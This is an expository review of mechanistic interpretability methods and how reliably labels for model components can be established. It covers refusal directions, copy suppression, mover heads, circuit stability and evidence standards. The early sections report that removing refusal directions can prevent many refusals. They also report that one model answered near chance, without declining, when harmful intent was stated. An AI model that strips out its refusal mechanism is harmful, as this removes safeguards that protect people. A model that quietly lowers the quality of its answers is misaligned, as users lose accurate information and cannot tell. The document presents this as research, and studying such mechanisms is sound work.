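A simple calculation shows how directions can be interchangeable when added but not when removed. Suppose each one is the sum of a part that all refusals share and a part specific to its category, at right angles and of equal length. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is in the range Joad and colleagues found. Adding either one supplies the shared part. But if an activation lies along direction 2, removing direction 1 leaves

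(shared + specific₂) − 0.5 × (shared + specific₁) = 0.5 × shared + specific₂ − 0.5 × specific₁

Half of the shared part is still there, along with everything specific to category 2, which may be enough for the model to refuse.

Joad and colleagues found a similar structure when they broke the directions into learned features. A small core of features recurred across the categories, and a larger set appeared in only one or a few. Adding the features most associated with refusal increased refusals, while adding random sets of features had much weaker and less regular effects. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) also supports a shared mechanism, because it found that refusal vectors obtained by different methods worked through similar circuits, which contained about 10% of the model's connections.

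The category-specific parts affect the wording of refusals, which a yes-or-no measure would miss. When Joad and colleagues added the direction for questions about a body or personal life, the model stressed that it was not human. Adding the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports the same for two broad types of refusal, "I don't know" and "I shouldn't". The directions for both types increased refusals, strongly in Llama and only slightly in Gemma, and changed the reason the model gave.

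### What information refusal depends on

If harm and refusal are separate, some part of the model must connect them. Reblitz-Richardson tested what information passes between them in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3. The experiment used 42 pairs of closely matched harmful and harmless requests, such as embezzling an employer's money and keeping honest accounts of it. He patched activations from one request into the other and measured the change along the refusal direction and a moral-judgement direction.

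He then repeated the patch with only part of the activation, limited to directions that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text. These are the shares of the full patch's effect that remained:

| Moral directions included | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

As the patch included more moral information, its effect on judgement kept growing, but its effect on refusal levelled off. Patching only the harm direction produced 0.33 of the full effect on refusal, close to where it levelled off. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong.

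The levelling off is reasonably well supported, since it appeared in both of the separate sets of pairs that make up the 42. The contrast with judgement is less certain, because the main comparison between the two has a confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. If patching the harm direction has a third of the effect, most of the change in the refusal signal came from something else. The experiment also measured activity along a direction in a model that seldom refuses, even when the harmful intent is severe.

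Other models gave different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral directions transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, so refusal in that model appears to depend on broad moral information. Qwen 2.5 7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to draw a conclusion. The evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational.

### A refusal feature that changes answers

So far, "refusal" has meant text in which a model declines. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which a model withholds information without declining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their questions, each of which had two possible answers. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, roughly what guessing would give. A model that reliably chose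 the wrong answer would have scored close to zero.

The model still seemed to represent which answer was right. A learned feature that marks correct answers was more active on the correct option in 93% of cases. Normally, certain attention heads select that option and pass on information about it. With the harmful statement, these heads attended about equally to both options, and often slightly more to the wrong one.

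Goel and colleagues traced much of this to one learned feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is active in ordinary conversations when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. This feature and features that detect harm in the text together reduce the heads' attention. Their effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing it only where it affects the attention of some heads in the middle layers worked just as well, which supports the proposed mechanism more directly than the first result alone.

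Suppressing a harm-detecting feature on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Harm detection may be spread over more features or layers than the response to harm. This is consistent with the separation between the two that Zhao and colleagues found using a different method on another developer's model.

The experiment also suggests that refusal components can do more than promote words such as "sorry", since one of them changed which information the model used. But this feature may not be the same as Arditi's direction, and the experiment did not include the reverse test. Adding the feature to questions without a harmful statement would show whether accuracy falls towards 50%. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

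### Which name the evidence supports

"A direction that controls refusal" is a well-supported label. Adding such a direction increases refusals in several families of models, whether researchers find it from averages, by optimisation or from learned features. Removing one has less uniform effects, but it can prevent many refusals. "The refusal direction" is a stronger label, because it implies that all refusals depend on one direction. The independent directions are evidence against that, as is the finding that removing a single-category direction usually does not end refusals in general.

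The shorter name also suggests that the direction has no other function, but whether that is true depends on the model. When Reblitz-Richardson removed refusal directions, OLMo's accuracy at moral judgement fell only from 75% to 73%, while Llama's fell from 75% to 60.4%. Removing random directions from Llama left its accuracy at 74.7%. A researcher who used the direction to study refusal in Llama would therefore also change how the model judges right and wrong.

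The two-way test can't show how the direction arose in training. OLMo's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, and Reblitz-Richardson used them to look for an earlier form of its refusal direction. Before the model learned to act as an assistant, the closest candidate had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to the final direction, about twice that of matched random directions, and it got no closer over 13 successive copies. This suggests that the direction formed mainly in the stage of training that teaches refusal. However, Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which models without that training refused some requests and refusal directions from chat models also worked on them. The later training may therefore have built partly on an existing mechanism.

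## Tests on other tasks, ordinary text and other models

When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from Llama, the model also became worse at moral judgement. Testing only refusal would not have revealed this, so specificity and generality need their own experiments.

### Double dissociation

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty when they infer what a part of the brain does from the effects of damage. If damage to area A harms task 1 but not task 2, A may do something that only task 1 requires, or task 1 may be more fragile, so that damage almost anywhere would harm it first. A double dissociation adds the reverse result, in which damage to another area, B, harms task 2 but not task 1. Fragility can't explain both results, because each task would have to be more fragile than the other.

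In the textbook example, the patient H.M., who lost parts of both temporal lobes in surgery, could repeat a short list of digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. Another patient, K.F., had damage elsewhere in the brain and could hold only a digit or two in mind, but learned new material normally.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, ran both halves of this test on attention heads. They built a set of 3,402 small questions, each assigned to one of eight functions. Two of these were retrieval, which means finding information in the text provided, and recall, which means remembering a fact. They trained a classifier to predict the function from the heads' activations, and labeled the heads that contributed most to its predictions "cognitive heads". Then they scaled each group's output almost to zero and counted how many of the model's answers still resembled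 the originals:

| Heads suppressed | Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, recall | Qwen3 8B, retrieval | Qwen3 8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7% | 83.8% | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2% | 33.3% | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Recall heads | 75.3% | 38.4% | 71.2% | 30.3% |

Two groups of heads in Qwen showed a double dissociation. Compared with random heads, each group mattered much more for its own function and made little difference to the other group's function.

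In Llama, suppressing the recall heads also damaged recall badly and retrieval only slightly. But suppressing the retrieval heads damaged recall even more, which a researcher who suppressed only the recall heads would have missed. Either "retrieval head" is too narrow a name for some of these heads, or the two groups overlap. On this measure, suppressing the matching heads did more damage in three of the four comparisons, although Ma and colleagues conclude that it always did. On COMET, another score of how similar two texts are, it did more damage in all four.

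### Three ways for a label to be wrong

A label is false if the component does not do the named job even on the inputs that suggested the name. The label "addition head" in Qwen was false in this sense because the head's activation carried no instruction to add.

A label is too narrow if the component does the named job and other work that the name leaves out. Tests on other tasks can reveal this, because removing the component also hurts performance on those tasks. A label is too broad if the component does the job in only some of the situations the name covers, as when a head that does induction is called an "in-context learning head". Testing the component on new inputs for the same task can reveal this problem.

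A label can be too narrow in one respect and too broad in another. The label "French translation head" would be both if the head translated into several languages but handled only single words.

### From "negative name mover" to copy suppression

When GPT-2 small had to choose between two names, its two "negative name movers" seemed to do nothing but harm, because they lowered the logit of the correct one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that imitates GPT-2's training data. They found that it lowers the model's loss there, and described its main role in three steps:

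1. Earlier components predict that a word already in the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. It lowers the word's logit, which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

In the name task, the head suppresses "Mary" because the name movers predict it and it is already in the sentence. This response does not depend on the word being a name. The head also suppresses the expected continuation of repeated sequences of random tokens, and did so more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small. The label "negative name mover" was therefore accurate for the original sentences but much too narrow.

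The weights support the new label. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself.

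To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything the head did except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of these they kept only the part that lowered that token's own logit. They then compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the head's direct effect altogether:

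effect explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression kept ÷ change with the head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%, but this figure depends on how one measures change. Copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's average effect on the loss but only 45% of the absolute size of its effects on individual tokens. The head raised the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowered it on, so these effects partly cancel out in the average, which can hide errors.

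The test was also fairly permissive. The researchers applied it to other heads in the last three layers, and although head 7 scored highest, one half of the restriction alone preserved more than 50% of the effect for many of the others. In a stricter version, they recalculated head 7's attention using only the model's current predictions and the identity of the earlier tokens. This preserved 25% of the head's effect, or 61% after they grouped related words and fitted a correction for each token. So copy suppression is head 7's main role on ordinary text, but what makes it attend to a word is only partly understood.

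Even the better label may be slightly too narrow. When the word the head attended to ranked second to tenth among the most suppressed words, the top-ranked word was usually closely related to it, such as "prison" when the text contained "prisons".

The new label also explains part of the self-repair in the name task. If a researcher removes the name movers, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the two negative heads have less to suppress and the logit of "Mary" recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in later components to these two heads. Researchers would not have predicted this from the label "negative name mover", which leaves out that the heads respond to other components' predictions.

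"Negative" was a poor description in other models as well. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found copy suppression heads that help with the name task in the Pythia models. Both names are already likely when these heads act, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer. The same operation hurts performance on the task in GPT-2 small.

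### Mover heads that copy colours

The name movers' label proved too narrow in a different way. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) first found the name circuit again in GPT-2 medium, a larger model with 384 heads. They then gave the model a task without names. A prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the pencil's colour.

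Path patching showed that the model solves the two tasks in similar ways. In the colour task too, early heads detect a repeated word (here "pencil") and mover heads copy the answer. The main difference is that "content gatherer" heads replace the inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from a wrong name. The content gatherer heads carry information about the object in question, which steers the mover heads towards the right colour.

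When Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads at each stage, the two circuits contained 32 different heads in total and shared 25 of them (78%). The heads that mattered most for copying names were largely the ones that copied colours, so "mover head" is a better label than "name mover".

An overlap like this would mean little if all circuits shared most of their heads, so the researchers compared two further tasks. In one, the model had to produce a year later than a given year. Only 17% of the components in the circuit for this task also belonged to the name circuit, and 22% to the colour circuit. The other task asked for capital cities, and 25% of its circuit belonged to both. These percentages are shares of one circuit, whereas the 78% overlap between names and colours is a share of the two circuits combined. As a share of either circuit alone, it would be 86% to 89%.

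The capital-city task also suggests that the label "mover" is incomplete. Four of the seven heads that moved the answer were mover heads from the other two circuits, but in this task they attended to a country and promoted its capital. This fits Elhelo and Geva's finding that name movers in GPT-2 small implement relations besides copying.

Shared heads could still work differently in the two tasks. Merullo and colleagues tested this using the colour questions, of which GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% correctly. The model always chose one of the three colours in the question, but often the wrong one. Its inhibition heads were active but did not favour the wrong colours. The researchers forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to divide their attention between the two wrong colours, just as these heads attend to the wrong name in the other task.

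| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than the change in the mover heads, because the researchers had to know the right answer to direct the inhibition heads to the wrong ones. They did not edit the mover heads. Yet after the change to the inhibition heads, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The name circuit predicts both effects, so the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads also works in a task outside the original study.

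The two tasks shared fewer heads in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, the tasks had five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of XL's top heads for the names task still behaved as mover heads in the colour task, though other heads had larger effects there. Larger models seem to have more heads that can do the same job, so a finding that two tasks share an operation may generalise even when a finding that they share heads does not.

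### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges and colleagues found something similar within single models as training continued. They studied the Pythia models, each of which has 154 published snapshots covering 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took its place, and the model's performance did not suffer. Late in training, the main "successor head", which promotes the next item in a series, such as Friday after Thursday, lost that behaviour just as another head gained it.

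To check whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads of each type again at each snapshot they examined. They then measured how much of every step in the name task depended on the expected types:

share = effect of ablating the expected heads ÷ effect of ablating all heads that could influence that step

These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in which name movers and copy suppression heads produce the answer. They stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed roles. They were also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with some differences between sizes. For example, only the smallest of these models did not use the heads that detect duplicate tokens.

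The researchers chose new heads at each snapshot by testing for the expected behaviour, so they were bound to find some that fitted. The high shares are still informative, because those heads could have turned out to contribute little. But a share just over 50% means other mechanisms could also contribute, and all the models came from one family with the same training data. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

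A label for a particular head should therefore name the snapshot as well as the model. The claim "this model uses name movers" is more likely to stay true after further training than "head 6 in layer 4 is a name mover". The study did not test whether either claim stays true after the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

### Labeling many heads at once

The studies of copy suppression and mover heads took a lot of work on a few heads. Newer methods score every head in a model automatically, which makes it easier to assign labels and more important to check them.

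Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that a model needs for mathematics, code, rhyming or swearing. Instead of ablating heads one at a time, they ablated random groups of them, usually 100 to 200 groups in all, and assumed that the effects roughly add up:

accuracy ≈ normal accuracy + sum of the effects of the ablated heads

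They solved for the individual effects with a method that sets most of them to zero, and took the five most harmful heads to lose. These are the changes in score, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Heads ablated | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Arithmetic | Code (MBPP) | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics heads | −40.6 | −60.2 | Not reported | −1.0 |
| Five code heads | Not reported | Not reported | −11.7 | −0.7 |
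| Five random heads | −6.0 | +0.9 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| One "universal" head | −77.3 | −85.3 | −58.4 | −37.9 |

The mathematics heads passed two useful checks. The researchers chose them using only GSM8K, but removing them lowered performance even more on the separate arithmetic test than on GSM8K. Removing them also harmed general performance no more than removing random heads did.

The last row shows why those general tests matter. If GSM8K were the only test, the universal head would look like the most important mathematics head in the model, but without it the model could hardly do anything coherent. When asked for different programs, it kept writing the same function for checking whether a number is prime. Bair and colleagues therefore filtered such heads out of their results. The name "universal" is a little too broad, since removing this head barely affected rhyming or swearing.

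The blank cells leave out half of the evidence needed for a double dissociation. In the four general tests, a model chooses among given answers, while in the code tests it writes a program. A head that helps with writing any long, structured text could therefore look specific to code. This is less of a worry for the mathematics heads, because the arithmetic test is also multiple choice. Two of those heads account for most of the damage. Earlier research had found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second, so "mathematics head" may be too broad a name for them.

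In a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a search for heads behind hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity led to a head in the first layer. Ablating it reduced the score on the biology questions from 64.5% to 23.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. But the label "hazardous biology head" would be too narrow, because ablation had much the same effect on MMLU, a general knowledge test that is also multiple-choice. It had almost no effect on school mathematics. Bair and colleagues suggest that the head is involved in handling the format of the questions, not their subject. Ablating it did not affect ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, so "multiple-choice head" would be too broad.

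In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and trained the gates to make the model better at a task. They trained the gates twice, once with a slight pressure to keep heads on and once with a slight pressure to turn them off. A head that stays on despite the pressure to turn off helps with the task, one that stays off despite the pressure to stay on interferes with it, and one that follows the pressure both times is irrelevant.

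In tests of syntax on four Llama models, fewer than 2% of heads helped in all ten runs, but about 70% helped in at least one. Different sets of heads were each enough for the task, so whether a head mattered depended on which others were switched on. The results were more consistent for mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads helped in every run.

Nam and colleagues then trained gates to preserve a model's ability to do a task from examples in the prompt while destroying its ability to do it from instructions, and vice versa. They trained the gates on five simple tasks, such as giving the plural of a word, and tested them on a sixth. For plurals, destroying the use of instructions only reduced accuracy from examples from 98% to 92%, but destroying the use of examples reduced accuracy from instructions from 98% to 21%. Testing plurals in the first direction alone would have suggested that the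 two abilities were cleanly separated. The preserved ability remained largely intact in both directions for only two of the six tasks, translation into French and changing the tense of a verb.

The three methods included different checks:

| Method | Other tasks | Tested in both directions | Random heads as a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive heads | Retrieval and recall, in two models | Yes | In all six models |
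| Compressed sensing | Four general tests, in six models | No | In one model |
| Causal head gating | Examples and instructions, in one model | Yes | Not in the main experiments |

The study of cognitive heads was the most thorough of these, but it cross-tested only two of its eight functions. Some of its labels also failed the comparison with random heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, suppressing the supposed mathematics heads left 80.1% of mathematical answers unaffected, while suppressing random heads left 69.7% unaffected.

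## Whether the evidence can single out one label

Even if an attention head's label fits the evidence from good tests of necessity, sufficiency, specificity and generality, a different label might fit it equally well. Statisticians say that data identify a claim if no other claim fits the data as well. For example, knowing that two numbers add up to 10 does not identify either number. If the first is also 4 larger than the second, they must be 7 and 3.

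### Two readings of one network

The XOR logic gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Imagine a network that computes it for inputs *A* and *B* with two neurons:

first neuron = 1 + *A* − *B*

second neuron = 1 + *B* − *A*

The network outputs 1 if either activation is above 1, and otherwise 0.

| *A* | *B* | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
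| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher counts a neuron as on when its activation is 2. The first neuron then detects "*A* without *B*", the second detects "*B* without *A*", and the output is 1 if either is on. Another researcher counts a neuron as on whenever its activation is above 0. The first neuron is then off only when *B* is 1 and *A* is 0, so it detects "*B* without *A*" by switching off, and the output is 1 unless both neurons are on. Both readings fit every row of the table, but they disagree about which neuron detects "*B* without *A*".

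An intervention can distinguish the two readings. When both inputs are 0, both activations are 1. If a researcher sets the first neuron to 0, the first reading predicts the output will stay at 0, because the neuron was already off, while the second predicts it will change to 1. The output stays at 0, so the second reading fails.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests always leave a single explanation. They trained networks small enough to check an enormous number of candidate explanations. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers first searched it for circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own and found 85. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways.

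They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that, under interventions, behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

The first set of numbers partly reflects the counting method, which counts two circuits separately even if they differ by only one unneeded connection. The 159 matches are more troubling because they all passed a test based on interventions, yet include two different algorithms.

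The problem grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation in the second search, and none did in the first. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so these small networks may exaggerate the problem, but nobody has shown that it disappears in larger models.

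Some researchers would accept several valid explanations, as long as each one predicts the model's behaviour and helps them control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. But explanations that have made the same predictions on every test so far may make different ones on the next. The two readings of the imaginary network gave the same predictions for all four inputs and differed only when someone set a neuron to 0.

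### Matching a network to an algorithm

The second kind of search relies on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for interpretability and warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

The indirect-object task shows how the method works. A simple algorithm for it has one internal variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. If the order is ABAB, as in "Mary and John … Mary gave a drink to", the algorithm answers with the second name, and otherwise with the first. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher takes these steps:

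1. Choose a mapping that says which part of the network's activations corresponds to the variable.
2. Run the algorithm on one sentence, but give the variable the value it has on another sentence.
3. Make the corresponding change in the network, by moving the mapped part of the activation from the second sentence into the first.
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

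The share of cases in which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search, the method in the dispute between Makelov and Wu, looks for a linear mapping, in which the variable corresponds to fixed directions. The theory itself allows any mapping, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction. For a reversible mapping *φ*, the patch is:

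patched activation = *φ*⁻¹(*φ*(target) with some entries replaced by those of *φ*(source))

They proved that if *φ* can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task perfectly matches any algorithm for that task. The proof needs some assumptions that they consider reasonable, including that every layer's activation still identifies the input and that every layer can lead to every possible output. Under these conditions, *φ* can in effect look up the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that produces it, so the mapping itself performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

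Sutter and colleagues found nearly the same thing in practice. With a flexible mapping, the ABAB algorithm matched Pythia models perfectly while their weights were still random. It also matched a 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly throughout training, although that model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A perfect match therefore can't show that a model uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a researcher will find the mapping. In a separate experiment, one algorithm never scored much above 50%, probably because the mapping wasn't flexible enough.

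One reply is to allow only simple mappings. Linear mappings gave more believable results, since their accuracy rose during training roughly as the 410-million-parameter model improved. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings. These mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. Researchers had the same difficulty in deciding how powerful a probe should be. Simplicity does not single out one explanation for circuits either. In the XOR study, more than one explanation tied for the fewest parts, and it is hard to see why a single extra neuron should disqualify another.

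Another reply is to judge a mapping by how well it predicts new cases. Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with a different set. This test is a useful way to filter out mappings because it doesn't require knowing in advance how the network encodes information. It works only if the new cases differ from the training cases in the right way, since the same kind of mapping had done well on new sentences with familiar names.

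These results cast less doubt on labels from methods that leave little to fit. Arditi and colleagues computed each candidate refusal direction by subtracting one average from another, which gives much less opportunity to create a match than training a network to find one. Later work on harm and refusal showed that their result could still support more than one name.

### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

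Before labeling a part, a researcher must decide how to divide the model into parts. With a sparse autoencoder, this includes choosing the dictionary size, which is the number of features it can learn. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. To compare two dictionaries, they added features from the larger one to the smaller one. A feature that improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the model's activations had supplied missing information, while one that worsened it mostly duplicated what was already there.

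In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in the smallest dictionary, which had 768 features. One of those 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". A researcher with only the smallest dictionary might have concluded that the model has no such feature.

Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can describe any coloured shape with six features, two of them active at a time. It can also use nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. Training favours descriptions with few active features, so a large dictionary tends to learn the combinations.

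Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the features of a large dictionary. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into simpler ones for science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E, among others. The simpler features accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions of the original features.

The label "Einstein feature" may accurately describe when a feature is active, but it doesn't show that the model represents Einstein as a single unit. Another dictionary would describe the same activation as a scientist, a famous person and something German. But Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a close counterpart when they compared dictionaries of the same size, so the features are not arbitrary. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which individual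 features were less stable between training runs than the spaces they occupied, so labeling a group of related features may be safer than labeling a single one.

### Circuits that depend on the sample

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) examines how much a circuit changes when someone repeats the search for it. A connection's importance is an average over inputs. In GPT-2 small, the effect of patching a connection varied so much across inputs that its standard deviation was often about half its mean. With a popular fast approximation of patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

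They then drew 100 new datasets at random from each original dataset, with some examples repeated and others left out, and searched for the circuit again each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as:

overlap = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. With paraphrased or newly generated prompts, it was about 0.8. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if it scores above 0.8 in the first kind of test.

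Changing the search method had a larger effect. The search was for the circuit that a one-billion-parameter Llama model uses to complete a span of years with a later year. One version of the method found a circuit of 28 connections that disagreed with the full model on 19% of inputs. Another found a circuit of 10 connections that disagreed on 20%. The reported overlap of 0.086 means that the two circuits shared only three connections, yet a researcher could have chosen either and reported almost the same accuracy.

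The results for the indirect-object task in the same model are weaker evidence of rival explanations. The overlap between some circuits was also below 0.1, but all of them disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so none explained it well. Some had as few as three connections, so changing a single connection would change the overlap a lot.

Instability is a different problem from non-identifiability. More data will bring two circuits together if they differ because each search used too few examples, but more data of the same kind won't help if both circuits fit the model's behaviour perfectly. Méloux and colleagues say that their experiments can't determine how much of the variation comes from each problem. Their measure of overlap also counts every connection equally, so a stable core could be hidden among minor connections that differ from one search to the next. A label for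 a head in that core would be more secure than the overlap suggests.

### An audit of what papers disclose

Economists who claim that one thing causes another normally state the assumptions under which their data identify the effect. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should do the same, because a high test score is no reason to think that only one mechanism could have produced it. They audited 10 well-known papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, although six partly discussed them. They found no such section in a second sample of 30 papers either.

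The second result adds little to the first. The two people who coded the 30 papers had only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and year, and an abstract can't show whether the paper has a particular section. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number of papers that treated a test score as sufficient support for a causal claim was 19 or 26, depending on the rule used to settle disagreements. One person coded the first sample, which Lin and Liu had selected deliberately, so neither sample can show how common the problem is.

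Some of the audit's summaries are also inaccurate. Lin and Liu write that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one, but Leask and colleagues do not give that figure, and the comparison they describe in most detail gives 43%. Lin and Liu also write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads in GPT-2 small, but the indirect-object circuit in that study has 26 heads. They record the study as having no test that could have proved it wrong, although Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test.

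Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend on these counts. They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption were false. For the name-mover circuit, one assumption would be that patching does not activate normally unused pathways. Makelov and colleagues later showed that patching a single direction can activate such pathways.

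### Proposed standards of evidence

Other researchers have proposed standards for the explanations themselves. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) treat an explanation as a program whose steps correspond to those of the network. The researcher must supply one function that translates activations into the program's symbols, and another that translates the symbols back into activations. The explanation then has to meet four conditions:

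| | Each step by itself | All the steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| The program's values match the network's | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
| The network's output stays the same when the program replaces the steps | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |

Each condition may fail on at most a small share of inputs, *ε*. The right-hand column matters because errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the explanation as a whole could be wrong on as many as 50%. The first row is the main difference from the usual test of causal abstraction, which compares only final outputs, so an explanation could pass that test even if its intermediate steps did not match the network's.

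Palumbo and colleagues applied these demanding conditions to small transformers. One of these models decided whether all the clauses of a short logical formula could be true together. The researchers concluded that the model first identifies the clauses and then tries different combinations of true and false.

These four conditions do not guarantee a unique explanation, and Palumbo and colleagues say that they may not be sufficient. The second reading of the imaginary XOR network passes all four without error if the researcher translates "both on" back into activations of 1 and 1, "first on, second off" into 2 and 0, and "first off, second on" into 0 and 2. Every replacement then gives the network activations it would have had anyway. The intervention that separated the two readings produced activations of 0 and 1, which no input produces. Researchers may therefore need unnatural activations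 to rule out a rival label, although these can also make a patch misleading.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for the community to develop guidelines by continuously reviewing work together. It outlines a system that grades claims from A to E, and a tool that uses a language model to check an explanation of a circuit against a list of required evidence. This check could reveal, for example, that a paper never tested its label on a control task, but it couldn't reveal a rival label that nobody had thought of.

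Hu and colleagues address rival labels most directly. A successful ablation shows that a part has a causal effect but not what causal role it plays, so they recommend following it with an experiment for which competing accounts of the role predict different results.

In one example, mice had to wait before making a movement, and neurons on both sides of the brain were active during the wait. Each side might have sustained its own activity, both might have held the same information as a backup, or each might have needed the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, the pattern of activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the wait ended. Together, the results suggest that either side can sustain the activity and restore it in the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone.

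### Published labels as an answer key

Researchers increasingly use AI agents to label components. One way to evaluate an agent is to compare its labels with those in published papers, which assumes that the published labels are correct. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. The agent ran its own experiments on the components of six published circuits, and a second model, GPT-5, judged whether its descriptions matched those in the papers. The agent seemed to do fairly well, but no better overall than a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments.

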